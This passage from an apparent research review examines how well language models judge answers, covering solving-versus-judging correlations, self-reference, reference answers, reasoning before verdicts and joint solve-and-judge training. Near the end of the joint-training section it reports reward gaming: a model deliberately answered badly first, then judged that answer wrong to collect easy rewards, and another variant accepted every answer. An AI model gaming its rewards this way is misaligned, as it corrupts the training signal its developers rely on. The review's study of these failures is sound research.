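This conclusion seems too strong. A correlation of 0.25 between two yes-or-no outcomes can reflect a difference that matters. If a judge solves half of the questions and gives the right verdict on 75% overall, a correlation of 0.25 means it is right about 86% of the time on questions it solved and 64% on the others. The partial correlations on MMLU Pro were between 0.13 and 0.29, so knowing the answer probably helped some of these judges, but they didn't use that knowledge consistently. This fits with the finding that the link between solving and judging became much stronger when the judges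 were shown their own answers.

The results for the other two sets are less reliable. One was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the judges almost always solved, leaving very few unsolved questions to compare. On those, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 0 and Mistral Large 2 had 91%. Such high scores also limit the possible correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly. If a judge solves 97% of the questions and gives the right verdict on 90%, the correlation can't exceed 0.53, even if every verdict on an unsolved question is wrong. The lack of correlations above 0.5 on GSM8K is therefore not very informative.

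Both GSM8K and the writing tasks also had only 100 questions. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.25 has a margin of error of nearly 0.2. MMLU Pro had 1,400 questions, which reduces the margin to about 0.05, so its result deserves most of the weight.

### How both results can be true

Solving and judging can correlate strongly across models but only weakly across questions. In an invented example, three models each answer 100 questions and judge one answer to each. Half of the judged answers are right, both for the questions a model solves and for those it doesn't, so the bias towards "correct" plays no role.

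| | Questions solved | Right verdicts on solved questions | Right verdicts on unsolved questions | Right verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40 | 26 of 40 (65%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 62% |
| Model Q | 60 | 45 of 60 (75%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 73% |
| Model R | 80 | 68 of 80 (85%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 84% |

Solving and judging are perfectly correlated across the three models, but within each model, the correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly is only about 0.05. Something that differs between the models, such as size or training quality, makes the better ones better at both.

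Someone choosing a single judge for all the work should use the first correlation and pick R. The second correlation helps in deciding which of R's verdicts to trust. Replacing R's verdicts with Q's on the questions R can't solve would be a mistake, because R judges 80% of those questions correctly, while Q judges only 75% correctly even among the questions it can solve. The choice is harder with real models, because the correlation within a model is usually larger than 0.05.

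The correlation across models is also less useful for choosing between similar models. Chen and colleagues compared models whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, which makes a trend easy to see. If three leading models all solve nearly every test question, a buyer can't use their solving scores to choose between them.

Judges' scores also track quality less closely among answers to the same request than across all answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the correlation between GPT-5.2's scores and answer quality was 0.87 across all answers but 0.70 among answers to the same request. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.47 and 0.27. The same-request correlation is the relevant one for a user who wants the best of several answers to one request. The link between solving and judging also depends on how judging is measured. Tasks that are easy to solve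 tend to be easy to judge, but Lu and colleagues found essentially no link between solving accuracy and verifier gain when models judged their own answers.

### Hard problems and strong writers

*Variation in Verification* compares 15 models while controlling for the bias towards "correct". The test used 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Every model wrote answers and judged answers from all 15, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a judge that accepts everything gets 50%. Better solvers were still better judges, so the bias can't explain the whole correlation across models.

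The strength of the link depended on the problem's difficulty, measured by how often the 15 models solved it.

- On medium problems, solved on 40–50% of attempts, judging improved steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard problems, solved on 10–30% of attempts, better solvers were hardly better judges. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%.
- On easy problems, solved on 80–90% of attempts, solving ability predicted judging among the weaker models. Models that solved more than about 90% of these problems differed widely as judges.

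Picking the best solver as the judge works well for tasks of medium difficulty. For easy tasks, a buyer has to test how well the candidates judge. For hard tasks, none of these models was a good judge.

Harder problems mainly made judges reject more right answers and had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught. Some of the judges' written reasoning suggests why, though the evidence is only case studies. A judge often works out its own answer and compares, so when it gets a hard problem wrong, it rejects a right answer for disagreeing with its own.

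Whether a judge caught an error depended more on which model had made it. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced a wrong answer, so the gap isn't simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradict themselves, while strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. The judge and the stronger model in this example come from the same family and may share some errors, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

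Replacing a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o helped most when weak or middling models had written the answers and the problems were of medium difficulty. It helped little with the strongest writer, which is a problem for scalable oversight, where the writer may be more capable than the judge. But a good judge can help a weaker writer a lot. On some fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 9B initially scored 10.3 points below Gemma 2 27B, and filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o reduced the gap to 2.5 points.

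### Judging work that a model can't fix

Much real work consists of revising drafts, where the relevant ability is repairing flaws. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether models judge worse when they can't make the repair themselves. A model planted one error in each of a set of good answers to hard requests. In one example, the error removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive users, so the command would have deleted every user.

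Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the damaged answers, once with feedback explaining the problem and once without. In 574 cases, Qwen3-8B removed the error only with feedback, so one of its two answers was clearly better. Gemini 3 Flash then judged the pairs whose errors it had fixed itself, with or without feedback. It picked the better answer 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback.

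Every pair had one repaired answer and one that still contained the error, so a bias towards "correct" can't produce this difference. But an error that is hard to notice would hurt both repair and judgment, so the result doesn't show that one ability depends on the other. 72.2% is still well above chance, so Gemini 3 Flash was a useful judge of many answers that it couldn't have repaired alone.

A stronger judge helped only when it was much stronger than the writer. On cases that Qwen3-8B had failed to fix unaided, that model picked the better answer 67.6% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 81% of the time. On 205 cases that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix unaided, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the better answer 54.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 54.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presumably found the same errors hard to see.

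Being unable to solve a problem may hinder a judge more when it has to mark a solution than when it only has to decide whether the solution is correct. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) argues that a model can find a gap in a proof without knowing how to solve the problem, but then can't tell whether the gap is a small omission or a fatal flaw. This is plausible, but it can't be the only reason models mark proofs badly, because they also do so when they are given a solution. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, into which people had inserted errors. Two expert markers, scoring out of seven, were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions. No model agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other, even when given a full reference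 solution and a marking scheme.

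## Solving the problem before judging the answer

Models that can solve a problem don't consistently use that ability when they judge answers to it. Lin and colleagues tested one remedy, self-reference, on their 11 judges. In self-reference, the judge first solves the problem itself, then uses its own answer as a reference when judging.

The judge first answers the question in a separate call. The judging prompt includes this answer as a "reference answer", with no mention of who wrote it. The prompt also contains instructions to solve the question again step by step and compare the new final answer with both the reference and the answer under judgment. This gives the judge a chance to catch a mistake in its earlier answer.

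Self-reference raised the partial correlation between solving a question and judging an answer to it correctly by about 0.35 on average. Of the 33 correlations, 22 rose above 0.5, a level none had reached before. On MMLU Pro, the largest set of questions, the correlations with self-reference were between 0.41 and 0.59.

But the correlation can rise because a judge gets worse at the questions it can't solve, which seems to have happened here. On MMLU Pro, self-reference improved judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly themselves. Lin and colleagues expect this cutoff to vary between sets of questions.

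### Why the judge's own accuracy matters

Suppose a judge solves each problem itself and accepts another model's answer only if it matches the judge's own. Let *g* be the judge's accuracy at solving the problems, *a* the other model's accuracy, and *s* the chance that their answers match when both are wrong. Assume also that whether one model is right doesn't depend on whether the other is.

- If the judge's own answer is right, its verdict is always right.
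- If the judge's answer is wrong and the other answer is right, the judge wrongly rejects it.
- If both answers are wrong, the judge rightly rejects the other answer unless both models made the same mistake.

The judge's accuracy is therefore

g + (1 − g)(1 − a)(1 − s)

The table shows what happens when the other model is right 60% of the time and wrong answers match 30% of the time.

| Judge's solver accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judging accuracy | Precision | F1 |
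|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 9% | 78% | 92% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 15% | 64% | 83% | 63% |
| 30% | 30% | 21% | 50% | 68% | 42% |

The partial correlation between the weakest judge's solving and its judging would be about 0.75, even though its verdicts are no better than chance. A high correlation under self-reference therefore doesn't show that a judge is good.

The cutoff for self-reference depends on how well the judge does without it. A judge that accepts everything would be 60% accurate in this example, and self-reference beats that once the judge solves more than 44% of the questions. Accepting everything scores 75% on F1, the measure Lin and colleagues used, and the judge has to solve more than 64% of the questions to beat that with self-reference. F1 favors lenient judges, and these judges were lenient, so the cutoff on MMLU Pro may be partly a result of using F1.

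A weak solver can still be a useful filter. Of the answers accepted by the judge that solves only 30% of the questions, 68% are right, compared with 60% of all answers, though this judge also rejects 70% of the right answers. Its verifier gain is positive when g is above s / (1 + s), about 23% here.

When a question has fewer possible answers, wrong answers match more often. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and the judge's accuracy equals its solver accuracy. On the writing tasks, the correct answer was the text people had preferred, which leaves few possible answers. This probably explains why the correlations rose most on those tasks, where three judges ended up above 0.9.

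The independence assumption is unrealistic, because both models tend to get hard questions wrong. The formula should therefore use the other model's accuracy on the questions the judge gets wrong. If that is 30% instead of 60%, a judge that solves half the questions reaches about 75% accuracy instead of 64%. But the two models may also give the same wrong answers, which raises s. If s rises to 0.6, the judge's accuracy falls back to 64%.

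### Questions the judge can't answer

The formula predicts that a judge's own answer helps on questions it can solve and hurts on the rest. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues measured the two groups of questions separately in *No Free Labels* (2025). They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, most of them about business and finance. Three analysts marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of answers without a clear majority verdict.

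Five of the models then judged the answers. In one task, they had to pick the right answer from a pair with one right and one wrong. Each judge did this with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a correct reference written by a person. The table gives agreement with the analysts as Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Judge | Solved: no reference | Solved: own | Solved: human | Not solved: no reference | Not solved: own | Not solved: human |
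|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Having their own answers helped all five judges on questions they had solved. On questions they had not solved, it helped none of them, and four did worse. For GPT-4o, a κ of 0.30 means picking the right answer in roughly 65% of pairs, and its own wrong answers reduced this to about 58%. Because the judges chose between two answers, a bias towards calling answers "correct" can't explain the difference between solved and unsolved questions.

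These figures also give a rough cutoff for how many questions each judge must solve before its own answers help on balance. GPT-4o gained 0.08 on solved questions and lost 0.14 on the others, so its cutoff is about 64% of the questions behind the pairs. The cutoff is near a third for Llama and Yi, and Phi-4 has none. The margins of error are wide, but the results support the view that no single cutoff applies everywhere.

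When the judges marked single answers, their own references made less difference, sometimes helping and sometimes hurting. With its own references, Llama did slightly worse on questions it had solved and slightly better on the rest. The evidence against having weak solvers judge with their own references therefore comes mainly from the comparisons between two answers.

With a human reference, GPT-4o judged answers to questions it couldn't solve almost as well as answers to those it could. So it could tell whether an answer agreed with a correct solution, but it had lacked the solution. Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, agreed with the analysts more when using human references than GPT-4o did when using its own references.

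A reference seems to help because it is correct, not because a person wrote it. The advantage of human references shrank when Krumdick and colleagues compared them only with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct. A slightly wrong reference was sometimes worse than an unrelated one or none, because judges rejected correct answers that disagreed with it.

Reference answers are also often wrong. MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models, came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of them, on maths and reasoning, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave a triangle's area as 0 and concluded that its corners lay on a line, but the area is 3.

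Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a judge deserves confidence only if it can answer the question or has a correct reference answer. This rule is sensible for their finance questions but too strict in general. Llama and GPT-4o still judged well above chance on questions they couldn't answer, and a judge can check a solution to a puzzle like Sudoku without being able to solve it.

Following the rule on hard questions takes human work. One way to reduce this work is to let the judge mark everything, have people mark a small sample, and use the sample to correct the judge's average error. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can cut the number of human marks needed by more than half. This limit applies to estimates of a model's overall quality, not to verdicts on individual answers.

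### When the judge overrules the reference

A correct reference helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the reference with a wrong answer and telling judges to mark by it. If the original reference was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new one might be another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or an unrelated person, Joyce John II. Each judge then marked one answer that matched the new reference and one that didn't.

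Many judges relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference answers. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 77.1% with plausible replacements and 49.8% with unrelated ones. A judge that rejected both answers every time would score 50%, and most of the new errors with unrelated references were rejections of answers that matched the reference.

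Larger models were not reliably better at following the reference. The judges resisted the reference more when the replacement was a famous person and when the question was about a fact that never changes. Both patterns suggest that judges override a reference when they have strong beliefs about the subject.

This is a serious fault in a judge that has to mark by an official answer key, especially when facts have changed since its training, but not always in one that has to find the truth. Krumdick and colleagues saw a few cases in which a judge noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it. A judge should defer to a reference only if the reference is more reliable than the judge.

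This resistance offers little protection under self-reference, because the reference comes from the same model. Lee and colleagues also tested judges on questions they had got wrong, giving each judge its own wrong answer as the reference. The judges followed the wrong answer about as well as they followed the correct one. So although a correct reference can help a judge that doesn't know the answer, the judge's own mistake can mislead it about as easily.

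Reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem in some models. GPT-5 lost at most 3 points on each of the four sets of questions. On the science questions with unrelated references, Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while the version that reasons at length fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the loss from plausible replacement references on all four sets but increased the loss from unrelated ones on three. Working through the question may reinforce the judge's own answer when the reference is absurd.

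### Reasoning first or answering at once

Most judges aren't given a reference answer, and whether they solve the problem themselves depends on how much they reason before giving a verdict. Studies disagree on whether this reasoning improves their judgments. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested three small Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. The judges picked the better of two answers to a request, seeing the answers in both orders. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged about 79% accuracy without reasoning and 90% with it, using less than twice the computation.

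Reasoning helped most in the reasoning category, where it raised the judge's accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1%. Giving the non-reasoning judge a reference answer from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised its accuracy only to 85.7%. On safety questions, a list of written criteria worked better than reasoning, with 95.3% accuracy against 87.7%. This makes sense if those questions mainly test whether an answer follows a policy, which leaves the judge little to solve.

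In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that reasoning often made models worse at judging maths answers. They tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and had 13 of them give both quick verdicts of up to 10 tokens, enough for a word or two, and reasoned verdicts of up to 8,192 tokens. Quick verdicts were more accurate on maths for 8 of the 13 judges, and reasoned verdicts were more accurate on general questions for 8 of the 13.

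The result on maths depends on the size of the judge. All seven models above 3 billion parameters did better with quick verdicts, by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points on average across the three sets of maths problems. Five of the six smaller models did better with reasoning. Laddha and colleagues attribute the difference between maths and general questions to the structure of the tasks, but the judge's ability seems to matter too.

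The two studies' results most likely conflict because Laddha and colleagues gave every judge the correct answer. To judge a maths solution, the judge only had to check whether two final answers matched, which a capable model can do without reasoning first. The Qwen3 judges had no reference answer in the main comparison, so they could only work out the answer by reasoning. Both studies tested Qwen3-4B. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 19 points in the reasoning category when it had no reference answer, but lowered it by 2.6 points on maths when it had one.

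Reasoning can also make judging worse when the answer is already known. Qwen2.5-3B, the model whose performance on maths fell most, mostly made errors on solutions with partly correct steps and a wrong final answer. It followed the plausible steps and accepted the result. Judges given the quick prompt were instructed to look only at the final answer, so the different instructions may explain some of the gap.

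This explanation fits the general questions less well. The judges had the correct answers there too, yet reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of which person or thing a sentence refers to. Laddha and colleagues say that such questions need step-by-step thought, but a judge with the answer key shouldn't need to work out what the sentence refers to. Perhaps the key and the answer were in different forms, since WinoGrande numbers its options and the scoring program had to convert them to letters. On HellaSwag, another general test, nearly all the best judges scored between 79% and 80%, which suggests a fault in the scoring more than a shared limit of ability.

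The natural way to test the explanation would be to have the same judges assess the same answers with and without reasoning, and with and without a correct reference. Neither study did this. Knowing what the judges do while they reason would also help, because a judge may check the steps it was shown without solving the problem itself.

The two studies also differ on whether reasoning makes a judge harder to mislead. In the Qwen3 study, reasoning made the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts more consistent when researchers, for example, padded the worse answer with extra words. Laddha and colleagues told five judges to adopt a certain attitude, such as being strict or lenient. Reasoning made three of them more sensitive to these instructions and two less sensitive. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its score from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned, but only from 88.2% to 86.9% when it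 answered at once.

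## What training on a task does to judging it

A model can also practise a task during training, before it judges anyone's work. To see how this practice affects its judgment, researchers can train one copy of a model to solve problems and another to judge answers, then have both judge a third model's work. Chen and colleagues did this in *Learning to Self-Verify*, where the two kinds of training left models about equally good at solving maths problems.

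### One model, trained in two ways

The experiment used three Qwen2.5 models that could already follow instructions, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each copy trained for 1,000 steps on the same set of about 17,000 maths problems.

At each step, the solving copy wrote eight answers to each of 128 problems. A simple program compared the final answers with the known ones and rewarded matches. The judging copy's steps were more complicated:

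1. It wrote eight answers to each of 128 problems, and the program labelled all 1,024 of them right or wrong. Right answers earned no reward.
2. The researchers discarded malformed or very long answers, and every problem on which all the answers were wrong.
3. From the rest they picked 128 answers to a wide range of problems. Half were right and half were wrong.
4. The model judged each of these answers eight times and earned a reward whenever its verdict matched the label.

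Both copies learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same item:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose six of the eight verdicts on an answer are right, and each right verdict gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right verdict has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes the text that led to the right verdicts more likely and the text that led to the wrong ones less likely.

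The even split in step 3 keeps a model from earning most of the rewards by giving every answer the same verdict. Without the split, if 90% of a model's early answers are wrong, it can earn 90% of the rewards by rejecting everything. Later in training, when most answers are right, it can earn most of the rewards by accepting everything. *RL Tango* (2025) reports that a judge trained without a correction for this imbalance quickly began to reject every answer.

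Step 2 also meant that the judging copy never practised on problems it always got wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about training a model to judge work beyond its own ability.

After training, the models judged solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
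|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge worked better than training to solve for all three models. Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving doesn't improve judging to a similar degree. The results for the two smaller models fit this conclusion, but those for the 7B model don't fit it well, because solving practice alone raised its judging accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from judging practice.

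The result for the smallest model is also weaker evidence than it seems about whether learning to solve helps with judging, because solving practice had barely improved the model's solving. Its score by majority vote over its own answers rose only from 52.2% to 54.2% on MATH500 and from 22.4% to 23.4% on another set, OlympiadBench. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained the same 1.5B model only to solve, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 53.2% to 61.6%, so solving practice can improve solving more than it did here.

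### Practice at judging is partly practice at solving

Training to judge also seems to improve solving. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the 1.5B model's majority-vote score on MATH500 rose from 52.2% to 55.2% after training to judge, and its OlympiadBench score rose from 22.4% to 25.8%. Both gains were larger than those from training to solve. Jiang and colleagues also found that a model trained only to judge became better at solving.

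One likely reason is that judges often re-solve the problem. *S²R* (2025) describes trying to collect examples of checking by instructing several leading models to verify answers without re-solving the problem. Most of them tended to re-solve it anyway. If the judging copies did the same, rewarding them for right verdicts often meant rewarding them for right solutions. The experiment would then compare two groups of models that both solve problems, and a judge-only evaluator that never works through a problem might turn out quite differently.

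Another explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that a model trained to judge gets better at noticing its own mistakes while it solves. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into unfinished solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked models to continue the solutions. The judging-trained model recovered from the errors more often than both the solving-trained model and the original. Both explanations could be true, since a model can practise solving and spotting errors at the same time.

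The judging-trained models also wrote much shorter solutions. The 7B version averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 for the solving-trained version. Its shorter solutions may have hurt it on some harder problems. It solved 11.7% of the problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), while the solving-trained version solved 18.1%. But it did slightly better than the solving-trained version on the 2024 exam, and each exam has only 30 problems.

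The researchers then combined the two kinds of training. The table gives average solving accuracy across the six sets of maths problems.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| 400 steps of judging, then 600 of solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases of solving and judging | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

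Alternating between training on the task and training on judging worked best for the 1.5B and 7B models, but it beat the better of the two used alone by at most 1.4 points. For the 3B model, it did no better than training on judging alone.

### Before and after reasoning post-training

Lu and colleagues found clearer benefits from learning to solve problems. They compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with the same models after reasoning post-training, which rewards correct answers. Solving accuracy rose by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3.

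After training, verifier gain (the improvement from keeping only accepted answers) rose in both families, especially Qwen3, when the models judged answers from other families. It fell when they judged their own answers. They rejected fewer right answers than before but accepted more wrong ones.

The comparison for other families' answers is fairer, because the judges assessed nearly the same answers before and after post-training. The two pools differed slightly because Lu and colleagues count base models and post-trained models as separate families. Qwen3's pool therefore included answers from the weaker Qwen3 base models, and the base models' pool included answers from Qwen3. Weak answers leave more room for improvement, which may have slightly inflated the benefit.

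When a model judges its own answers, post-training changes the answers as well as the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, both before and after training. If the solver is right 40% of the time, about 67% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 27 points. If training makes the solver right 75% of the time, 90% of accepted answers are right, but the gain is only 15 points, even though the judge is just as good as before.

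Reasoning models often check their answers while solving, which may also reduce the gain. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. Such checking would explain Qwen3's small gains, but not why post-training also reduced the gain for Qwen2.5, which almost never used these phrases.

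### Why the two studies differ

The studies partly agree that practice at solving problems makes a model a better judge. Lu and colleagues found a substantial average improvement across models of many sizes. Chen and colleagues found that practice helped their largest model judge another model's work but made their 3B model worse at it.

Model size doesn't easily explain this. Small models might be unable to turn what they learn about solving into better judgments, but the effect of solving practice doesn't grow steadily with size, even within the first study. It was 0.4 points for the smallest model, −4.6 for the middle one and 4.4 for the largest. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5 base models of the same three sizes judged their own answers before and after training to solve. Judging accuracy rose from 20.2% to 26.8% for the smallest model and from 25.3%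 to 35.8% for the middle one, but fell from 50.5% to 46.6% for the largest.

The difference in training seems more important. Chen and colleagues started from models that had already been post-trained, and added practice on maths alone. Lu and colleagues started from base models and measured the effect of all of post-training, which also teaches a model to follow instructions. A judge has to follow instructions to give a usable verdict, so part of the large benefit that Lu and colleagues found may come from general training that Chen's models already had, rather than from practice at solving problems.

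The choice of metric matters too, as the results in *Trust, But Verify* show. The researchers trained one version of each model only to solve and another both to solve and to judge. These are the figures for the 7B models judging their own answers:

| Problem set | Solving only: solved | Solving only: judged correctly | Both: solved | Both: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.5% | 75.9% | 74.8% | 83.8% |
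| AMC 2023 | 51.3% | 56.5% | 55.9% | 72.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | 41.6% | 36.7% | 65.9% |
| Minerva Math | 34.2% | 37.3% | 34.6% | 48.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.1% | 21.7% | 12.5% | 75.0% |

A model that accepts all its own answers judges them correctly exactly as often as it solves the problem. The solving-only model's judging accuracy is close to its solving accuracy on four of the five sets, and the smaller solving-only models show the same pattern. These models probably learned to solve problems but still accepted nearly all their own answers, so their judging accuracy could rise simply because more of those answers were right.

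Jiang and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake. One of their comparison methods, SCoRe, trains a model to answer a question and then revise its answer, with rewards only for right answers. After this training, a 7B model recognised 74.6% of its own right answers, up from 57.8%, but the share of its wrong answers that it caught hardly changed, from 14.3% to 15.2%. This resembles what Lu and colleagues found when models judged their own work. Practice at solving seems to improve a model's ability to recognise its own right answers much more than its ability to catch its own mistakes.

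### Training one model to do both jobs

A model trained both to solve problems and to judge solutions could have an advantage over one trained only to judge, because what it learns from one task might help with the other. Jiang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. In their method, a model answers a maths problem, judges its answer, and tries again only if it judges the answer wrong. It earns a reward for each correct answer and each correct verdict. For comparison, they trained the same 1.5B model only to judge. All versions then judged solutions from RewardBench, a public test of judges.

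| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None of this training | 23.9 |
| Judging only, on a fixed set of answers | 72.0 |
| Judging only, on newly written answers | 78.1 |
| Solving and judging | 78.5 |

The model trained for both jobs was only 0.4 points better than the best judge-only version. The source of the training answers mattered much more. The judge-only version trained by judging new answers from the current model after each update scored 6.1 points higher than the one trained by judging answers the original model had written before training began.

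Much of the improvement over the untrained model may come from learning to state a verdict properly. When the untrained model judged its own answers to MATH500, it accepted 52.9% of the right ones and rejected 4.4% of the wrong ones. If it had always given a verdict, it would have accepted 95.6% of the wrong answers, a much higher rate than for the right ones. More likely, many of its replies contained no usable verdict.

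In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a model learned to solve maths problems while also learning to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each of its solutions was correct. It judged solutions about as accurately as a separate judge trained on solutions from the same run, so its main advantage was that it needed no second model.

Learning both jobs can also hurt one of them. Sareen and colleagues combined the two objectives as

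total objective = solving objective + λ × judging objective

A larger λ gives judging more weight. With GRPO, raising λ increased judging accuracy from about 50% (chance on the balanced test) to about 80%, but reduced solving accuracy from about 54% to 35%. With Leave-One-Out PPO, judging improved by a similar amount, while solving accuracy was highest at λ = 1 and declined only slightly at higher values. The conflict between judging and solving therefore depends on the training method.

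The best evidence that practice at solving a task improves a judge comes from an older paper, *Generative Verifiers* (2024), in which some judges learned only from examples of good verdicts and others also learned from correct solutions. Adding the solutions made the judges better at picking out right answers on every task tested, including school maths, where a different model had written the answers. But too many solutions made at least one type of judge worse. These judges learned by imitating correct solutions, while the models in the newer studies learned from rewards for their own attempts. A judge may learn more from seeing a correct solution than from making another attempt, but none of these experiments compares the two directly.

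Other recent studies favour joint training but don't compare it with an equally well-trained separate judge. In *Trust, But Verify*, the jointly trained models judged their own answers more accurately than GPT-4o or Math-Shepherd-7B, a model trained only to judge. But the joint models had practised on their own answers and on the scoring scheme used in the test. On the hardest problems, from AIME, the jointly trained 7B model judged 75.0% of its own answers correctly. But it solved only 12.5% of the problems, so a judge that called every answer wrong could have reached about 87%.

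*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions. When choosing among several of its solutions, this model did 7–9% better than both a model trained only to solve and a model trained to solve and to score solutions one at a time. This suggests that the form of the judging practice matters as well as the amount. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar advantage on maths problems with images. When choosing among its own answers, a model trained to both solve and judge reached 65.0%, while a model trained only to solve reached 60.8%. The solving-only model reached 62.9% when its most common answer was used instead.

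A judge also has to keep up with a solver that is still learning. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that a judge made more and more errors when researchers stopped training it but kept training the solver, while its errors fell when both kept learning. *Trust, But Verify* likewise found that judging accuracy dropped significantly when the practice answers came from another model instead of the one being trained. Joint training supplies the solver's latest answers automatically, but a separate judge can get them too if its developers keep collecting them.

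Using one model as both solver and judge creates a further risk, because the model can make its answers easier to judge by answering badly. Jiang and colleagues removed the reward for the first answer while still rewarding the verdict on it and the revised answer. The model began to call almost every first answer wrong. They attribute this to the model having no incentive to answer well the first time, since it could get an easy reward by answering carelessly and judging that answer wrong, then still get the reward for a correct second answer. When they rewarded only the model's last output, it called every answer correct. Rewarding each answer and each verdict separately prevented both failures.

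## Judges trained only to judge, and judges that run the work

Developers can train a model to judge maths by checking its verdicts against an answer key. Most work has no answer key, so they usually train judge-only evaluators on preference labels. Each label records which of two answers to a request a person or a trusted model preferred. The judges don't practise the task during this training, although the general models they start from can usually do it to some degree.

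### Making a judge-only evaluator

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler way to train on these labels. The model reads a request and two answers, and training makes it more likely to give the labelled verdict. With reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and verdict, and gets a reward when the verdict matches the label.

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training set had 100,000 examples, with scores from GPT-4 for both answers. The judge had to reason about the two answers and score each from 1 to 10. Its reward had four parts:

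- **Format:** 1 for a well-formed reply, and a penalty of 0.5 or 1 for a faulty one.
- **Order:** 2 if the judge ranked the answers as GPT-4 had, and −1.5 if it didn't.
- **Closeness:** 1 if both scores matched GPT-4's exactly, or 0.6 if the order was right and the scores were off by at most 2 in total.
- **Margin:** 0.2 if the order was right and the judge's scores were at least as far apart as GPT-4's.

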